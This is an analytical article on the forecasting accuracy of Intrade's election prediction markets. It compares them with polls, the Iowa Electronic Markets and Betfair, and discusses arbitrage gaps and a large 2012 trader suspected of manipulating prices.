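The five states priced closest to 50 that night, Florida, Iowa, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin, account for 61% of the 2004 score. Prices near 50 were reasonable there because three of the five races were very close, so the higher score reflects harder contests more than worse forecasting. In 2004, Intrade's error was 46% lower than the error from repeating the previous election's map, compared with 28% lower in 2012. Once the prices are debiased, 2004 also has a better score than 2012.

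Intrade's 2004 score also depends on the hour at which its prices are sampled. McCluskey notes that prices were wrong for a few hours on the afternoon of election day, when traders reacted to misleading exit polls.

### Did traders make good use of the polls?

Wang (2012), writing in *Predictions* on 24 September, argued that Intrade was an inefficient market for polling data and tended to lag behind well-aggregated polls. His own estimate of Obama's chance of winning had stayed between 87% and 91% since early August, while Intrade's price was well below that and had only recently begun to rise. His probability that Democrats and their allies would keep control of the Senate rose from 65% in late August to 88% on 19 September, and Intrade's price followed later. He blamed traders' overestimates of how much a race can change, and thin trading until late in the campaign.

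The final scores support the first complaint, at least for 2012. Wang also expected Intrade's prices to catch up with the polls by mid-October, but the price for a Democratic president fell sharply after the first debate and was still about 66 on election morning. Intrade did better than Wang's method on the House of Representatives. He gave the Democrats a 74% chance of taking it, while Intrade's traders favoured the Republicans, who kept it.

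Silver questioned who was trading. Daily Kos' *Rogue Trader* (2012) quotes him on what looked like a single buyer who raised Romney's price from about 41 to 49 within minutes in October. He had made a similar point about large orders for McCain four years earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Political Exchange* (2008). Whatever the buyer's motive, a price that one person can move by eight points may not reflect what current polls imply.

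Even a forecast that makes poor use of polls can improve a better one if its errors are different. Rothschild (2015), in *Combining forecasts for elections*, tested this on 202 presidential and Senate races from 2004 to 2010, using three forecasts for each race, based on polls, on Intrade prices, and on fundamentals such as incomes, incumbency and past results. He also re-estimated the multiplier in the price correction and got 1.67, close to the original 1.64. It stayed near that level from 130 days before the vote until the last few days, so the bias did not shrink much as the wait for payment got shorter.

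Debiased prices were slightly more accurate than polls early in the campaign and about equal to them after Labor Day. The best mixture weighted fundamentals, polls and prices equally 130 days before the election. The weight on fundamentals then fell steadily to zero, leaving polls and prices with half each on election day. These results are more favourable to polls than those of Rothschild's 2008 study, and they are based on more elections. Prices improved forecasts of the probability of winning but added almost nothing to forecasts of a candidate's vote share, which makes sense because a certain winner trades near 100 whether the margin is five points or 25.

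Rothschild published the combined forecast during the 2012 campaign, before the result was known. Polls were more accurate than prices for about 30 days early on, and prices were more accurate for about 45 days from late summer. The combined forecast stayed close to whichever was more accurate. The market forecast averaged Intrade's prices with Betfair's whenever both were available, so these results do not measure Intrade's accuracy alone.

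### Markets and models in 2024

Studies of the 2024 election mostly favour the markets, this time over polling models as well as polls. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues, 2025) found that the exchange Polymarket predicted the result better than polls, especially in swing states, but it used raw polls, as Berg and colleagues had. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) used data partly supplied by the exchange Kalshi to compare markets with poll-based models over the last month of the campaign. In the national race, four markets without tight betting limits had average Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for three models, including FiveThirtyEight. The markets gave Donald Trump a 57 to 60% chance and the models gave him 50 to 51%, so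 the gap again comes from a modest difference in the probability given to one winner. In 24 thinly traded House districts, FiveThirtyEight did better, scoring 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241.

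## Intrade's prices beside the Iowa Electronic Markets and Betfair

The Iowa Electronic Markets and Betfair are a useful check on Intrade because traders on all three exchanges could read the same polls. When their prices differed, the reason must have been the contracts, the rules or the traders themselves.

### Contracts and stakes at the IEM

The comparison with the IEM covers only the national race, because the IEM had no contracts on the presidential vote in individual states. The IEM's national contract paid out on the winner of the popular vote, whereas Intrade's paid out on the winner of the presidency. In 2016, three years after Intrade closed, the two would have paid out on different candidates.

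An IEM trader can always buy a full set of contracts, one for each candidate, from the exchange for $1 or sell a set back for $1, as Gruca and Rietz (2024) explain in *Iowa Electronic Markets*. Since a set always pays $1, its prices should add up to $1. The last trades happen at different times, however, and their prices often add up to slightly more or less than $1, so researchers divide each price by the total.

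Intrade had no equivalent of the $500 limit that kept the IEM tiny. A press release in Farrell (2008), *Iowa prediction market*, puts the value of all the IEM's winner-take-all trades between June 2006 and the eve of the 2008 election at $204,536, and of all its vote-share trades at $8,342. In 2012 one trader on Intrade lost more than thirty times the IEM's winner-take-all total.

### Prices and errors in three elections

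The table gives both exchanges' late prices for the eventual winner. The shares are percentages of the two-party vote.

| Election | Winner | Intrade | IEM, winner-take-all | IEM, vote share | Actual share | Vote-share error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bush | 53.4 | About 50 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 2.2 |
| 2008 | Obama | 93.1 | 93.6 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 0.2 |
| 2012 | Obama | 65.8 | 62.1 (a week earlier) | 51.1 | 52.0 | 0.9 |

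The 2008 winner-take-all prices are the final prices listed in Crikey's *Returning the SP*, which also lists Betfair at 95.0. The IEM price had been 90 at midnight before the vote. The 2012 figure is from 30 October, when Obama traded at 63.8 and Romney at 38.9, according to the University of Iowa's *Iowa Electronic Markets sees Obama winning popular vote* (2012).

Gruca and Rietz put the average election-eve error of the vote-share contracts in presidential elections at 1.34 points, so 2004 was a poor year and 2008 an excellent one. According to Erikson and Wlezien (2012), a vote-share contract on Obama paid 54 cents in 2008, which fits his 53.7% of the vote. In 2012 the IEM had Obama ahead by 50.9 to 48.7. This understated his lead by nearly two points, since he won 52.0% of the two-party vote, according to *Combining Forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2013). Solman (2012) was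 impressed by the forecast in *They All Got it Right*, but he compared it with an early count of 50 to 48.4 that included minor candidates.

*Accuracy of Combined Forecasts for the 2012 Presidential Election* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) reports that the IEM's average error was 0.96 points over the whole of 2012 but 1.21 points from 1 October. The 2013 paper's figures imply that over the last 100 days the IEM was more accurate than discounted polls in 2004 and 2008 but less accurate in 2012.

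### The split on 2 November 2004

*Watching the Markets* (Weatherson 2004) recorded Bush at about 56 on Intrade and a slight lean to Kerry at the IEM on the morning of the 2004 election. Both markets could have been right if Kerry had won the popular vote and Bush the Electoral College. Weatherson thought this unlikely, because nearly every poll that reported battleground and national support separately showed Kerry doing better in the battleground states. A reader pointed out that Intrade's own popular-vote contract also leaned to Bush. Different payout rules therefore can't explain the split between the two markets.

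Thin trading better explains the IEM's lean to Kerry. Two days earlier the IEM had Bush at 54.4 and Kerry at 44.5, according to the Daily Bruin (2004). The exchange had also split each candidate's contract in two, depending on whether he won with more or less than 52% of the vote, which spread its few traders over four contracts. In comments under his own post, Daniel (2004), *A day late and about a million dollars short*, reported that Kerry's price moved between 46 and 51 while he watched. James Surowiecki, who wrote *The Wisdom of Crowds*, added that the last trade prices of the four contracts added up to 102. If Kerry's two contracts accounted for 51 of that, Bush's accounted for the other 51, and the market favored neither candidate.

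The IEM's prices had also puzzled people a week earlier, when its winner-take-all contracts had Bush ahead by 61 to 39 but its vote-share contracts had the race level. *Online exchanges let political junkies bet on candidates they think will win* noted the discrepancy, and Salon (2004) concluded that the winner-take-all price was off. The two prices were closer than they look, because a 61% chance of winning corresponds to an expected vote share of only 50.6% if the vote-share forecast has a standard error of two points.

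Bush won both the popular vote and the presidency. Intrade's price was more accurate that morning, and steadier, though 56 against 50 is a small advantage in a single election.

### The leaked exit polls

That afternoon Intrade's traders made a much larger mistake. At about 3 p.m. early exit polls leaked, pointing to a Kerry victory. Bush's price fell from about 55 to 30, stayed near there for several hours, and then rose to 95 shortly before the election was called. Rothschild and Sethi take these figures from a study by Erik Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, which also found that S&P 500 futures fell 1% after the leak and rose 1.5% once the error became clear. By Daniel's account, Kerry's price at the IEM was soon between 57 and 60, and then both exchanges' websites stopped responding.

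A price of 30 for the eventual winner scores very badly, but it is hard to call it foolish, since stock traders with far more money at stake believed the same polls. Using one exchange to check another is risky because bad evidence that reaches everyone can move all the prices together, and their agreement is then little evidence that they are right.

### Polls and three exchanges in one study

Vaughan Williams and Reade (2016), in *Forecasting Elections*, applied the same tests to polls, the IEM, Betfair and Intrade. They collected 19,277 polls from 394 American elections and hundreds of thousands of market prices, including Intrade's state contracts for 2004 and its individual trades for 2008. They converted the polls into probabilities using only earlier data, so a forecaster could have done the same at the time.

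They first counted how often the favourite won. They then fitted a line

*W* = *α* + *βp*

where *p* is the forecast probability and *W* is 1 if the candidate won and 0 otherwise. For unbiased forecasts *α* is 0 and *β* is 1. A *β* above 1 indicates the favourite-longshot bias. The last column below works out what their fitted lines imply for a forecast of 80%.

| Forecast | Favourite won | *α* | *β* | Implied chance at 80 |
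|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | 71.0% | −0.003 | 0.999 | 80% |
| IEM, winner-take-all | 79.8% | 0.082 | 0.842 | 76% |
| Intrade | 84.0% | −0.020 | 1.044 | 82% |
| Betfair | 85.5% | −0.062 | 1.189 | 89% |

Of the three exchanges, Intrade had the prices closest to the true frequencies, and its *β* was 1.003 in the last week before an election. This is hard to reconcile with Rothschild's correction, which would raise a price of 80 to about 92. The most likely reason is that the two studies weight contracts differently. Vaughan Williams and Reade count every trade, so heavily traded contracts dominate, while Rothschild gave a safe state with hardly any trading the same weight as Ohio.

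The ranking of the exchanges is less reliable because each exchange was scored on a different set of elections. Only the 2008 presidential race has comparable data for all of them. In that race, the favourite was the eventual winner in 99.8% of Betfair's prices and 88.1% of Intrade's, but because Obama led for most of the campaign, these figures mainly measure how long each exchange had McCain ahead.

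### The gap with Betfair in 2012

Betfair's nearly identical contract on the presidency allows a closer comparison, yet in 2012 its price was rarely the same as Intrade's. At 4 p.m. Eastern time on 3 October, hours before the first debate, a trader on Betfair was offering Romney at 19.6 while buyers on Intrade were bidding 29.8. Rothschild and Pennock use this moment to show how anyone with an account at both exchanges could have locked in a profit, by buying Romney on Betfair and selling him on Intrade. In cents per contract paying $1, the results are:

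| Outcome | Bought on Betfair at 19.6 | Sold on Intrade at 29.8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney wins | +80.4 | −70.2 | +10.2 |
| Obama wins | −19.6 | +29.8 | +10.2 |

The trade requires 19.6 cents on Betfair and 70.2 cents on Intrade, so the 10.2-cent profit is a return of about 11% in five weeks. Betfair took up to 5% of most customers' winnings, which would be about 4 cents if Romney won and nothing if he lost. That leaves at least about 6 cents before Intrade's monthly fee and the cost of converting between dollars and pounds.

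The prices for Obama were more than five points apart on 64 of the last 85 days, although trades like this should push the two prices together. The gap widened as the election approached, even though the money would be tied up for less time. Rothschild and Pennock tested whether the opportunity was real by making such trades themselves, on randomly chosen markets over eight days. They put in $3,686 and earned 6.38% after transaction costs. New orders kept appearing to replace the ones they took, and their trades had no lasting effect on the gap.

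They estimate that an investor could have made $15,000 to $20,000 this way over the last few months of the campaign. That was too little to interest a bank, and a small trader had to worry about exchange rates and about one of the exchanges failing. The worry about failure was reasonable, since Intrade took eight months to finish repaying its customers after it stopped trading. Few people could easily use both exchanges, because Betfair barred Americans and Intrade catered to them.

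André Gloria, an MBA student whom Solman followed through the campaign, made 11.5% by trading between Intrade and the betting sites. He thought that bettors abroad heard mostly good news about Obama and priced him too high. The IEM's price gives this some support, because the IEM was open to Americans and its $500 limit kept out large traders, yet it still had Obama at only about 62 a week before the election. Part of that low price must reflect the IEM's popular-vote contract, because Obama was more secure in the Electoral College than in the national polls.

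Intrade was sometimes the faster exchange. During the 2012 primaries, the best forecast of Betfair's price twelve hours later gave about 60% of the weight to Intrade's current price and 40% to Betfair's. Gloria's best trades came during the first debate, when Intrade's price adjusted within about half an hour and the betting sites took about an hour.

### The trader who lost $6.9 million

Intrade gave Rothschild and Sethi a record of every trade in its 2012 presidential market, which identified traders by number, not name. The record covers 6,300 accounts, about 287,000 transactions and 12.9 million contracts. The busiest 1% of traders accounted for 67% of the volume. Of those who traded Obama or Romney, 87% bet in only one direction. Traders who took positions on both sides without strongly favouring either look most like the informed investors of economic theory. They made up 6% of accounts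 and 15% of the volume.

One account, which the paper calls Trader B, bet only on Romney and against Obama and lost $6,882,186. In the last two weeks he supplied about a third of all the money backing Romney. On the afternoon of election day he had bids in place for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 and offers of more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Obama's price could not rise past about 70 until other traders had bought everything on offer.

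Betfair's price for Obama began to climb at about 7:30 p.m. Eastern time. On Intrade, buying the nearest offers would have cost more than $100,000, and nobody could send new money to the exchange at short notice. Trader B spent more than $375,000 over the next hour and a half to hold Intrade's price. The gap between the two exchanges' prices peaked at over 23 points at 8:05 p.m. At about 9 p.m., as polls closed in Colorado, he withdrew his orders and Obama's price on Intrade jumped to Betfair's level.

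In theory, a trader who holds a price too high or too low offers other traders easy profits, and their trades should correct it. That seems to have happened in 2004. According to a comment under Daniel's post, one person sold $100,000 of Bush contracts and drove the price down to 10, but it very quickly returned to 55. Trader B instead placed large standing orders at prices that looked plausible, and other traders ran out of cash at the exchange before he did.

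Trader B can't have caused the whole gap, though. He held nearly all his contracts to the end, and the median holding time was about six days, so he bought half of them in the last week. Betfair had priced Obama higher than Intrade had on nearly every day of 2012. His trading is a good explanation for the extreme prices on election night, but only a partial one for the gap in the autumn.

### Conviction, hedging or manipulation?

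The trader who bet heavily on Romney on Intrade may simply have believed that Romney would win. A bet on Romney was 20 to 25% cheaper on Betfair, where a large bettor would normally have gone, but an American could not legally open an account there, so Rothschild and Sethi do not rule this explanation out. The trader's orders on election day are harder to explain this way. Someone who only wants a good price has little reason to leave huge offers open while results come in, because better-informed traders will accept them whenever the price is wrong.

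Hedging looks less likely. In 2004 share prices rose with Bush's chances, so an investor who had bet against the stock market could have bought Republican contracts as insurance. In 2012 share prices no longer rose with the Republican's chances. S&P futures slipped a little on the night of the first debate, when Obama's price fell from about 71 to 65, and rose modestly on election night when he won. A hedge against narrower holdings, such as shares in a single industry, remains possible.

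Rothschild and Sethi find political manipulation more plausible. News reports constantly quoted Intrade's prices, and a respectable price for Romney might have encouraged donors, volunteers and voters. Almost $7 million is a lot to lose on a bet but little compared with the $2.6 billion spent on the presidential campaign. The trader also withdrew just after the last swing state finished voting, which fits this explanation. But about an hour later, when there were no swing-state votes left to influence, the trader returned to back Romney at a lower price, which looks more like gambling than campaign strategy.

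The effect on the price is much better established than the motive. If the aim was to change opinion, it probably failed, because the press was already discussing possible manipulation and anyone could look up Betfair's price.

### Did the distortion reach the state contracts?

Rothschild and Sethi's data cover only the national market, so they can't show whether Trader B also bought Romney in Ohio or Florida. His national trades could have distorted state prices anyway, because traders who compare related contracts can carry a distortion from one to another. Rothschild and Pennock found similar gaps between Intrade and Betfair in contracts on the winning party and on the number of electoral votes. On election morning Obama's price in Ohio, the pivotal state, almost matched his national price, so if the national price was too low, Ohio's was too.

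That match doesn't prove that the distortion spread, because state traders may have distrusted the polls for their own reasons. Traders also seem to have neglected Intrade's minor contracts at busy moments. After the New Hampshire primary in January 2012, Jon Huntsman's price for second place collapsed while Ron Paul's barely moved, so for a few minutes a trader could buy contracts on every candidate for a total of 59 cents and be sure of collecting a dollar. If state prices adjusted that slowly, a brief distortion could have failed to reach them, but one that lasted weeks probably would have.

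Suppose Intrade underpriced Obama by ten points in Florida, Colorado, Virginia, New Hampshire, Ohio and Iowa, and its prices in every other state were sound. By a rough calculation, correcting those six prices would improve its 2012 Brier score from 0.028 to about 0.019, still twice Silver's 0.009. In Florida, which Intrade called wrongly, Obama would have opened at 43 instead of 33 and still been the underdog.

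### Similar suspicions in 2008

About 50 days before the 2008 election, McCain's price on Intrade drew level with Obama's. Vaughan Williams and Reade think it quite likely that a single trader had pushed it up. McCain was also doing well in the polls after the Republican convention, which probably explains some of the rise. But Obama remained the favourite throughout on both Betfair and the IEM, which suggests that something specific to Intrade also raised McCain's price there.

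Rothschild and Pennock note that Betfair also priced Obama higher than Intrade did in 2008, by about as much as in 2012. The 2008 gap closed by mid-October and was under two points in the final prices, so whatever pushed McCain's price up in September had little effect on Intrade's election-eve forecast. In 2012, the gap was widest while the votes were being counted.
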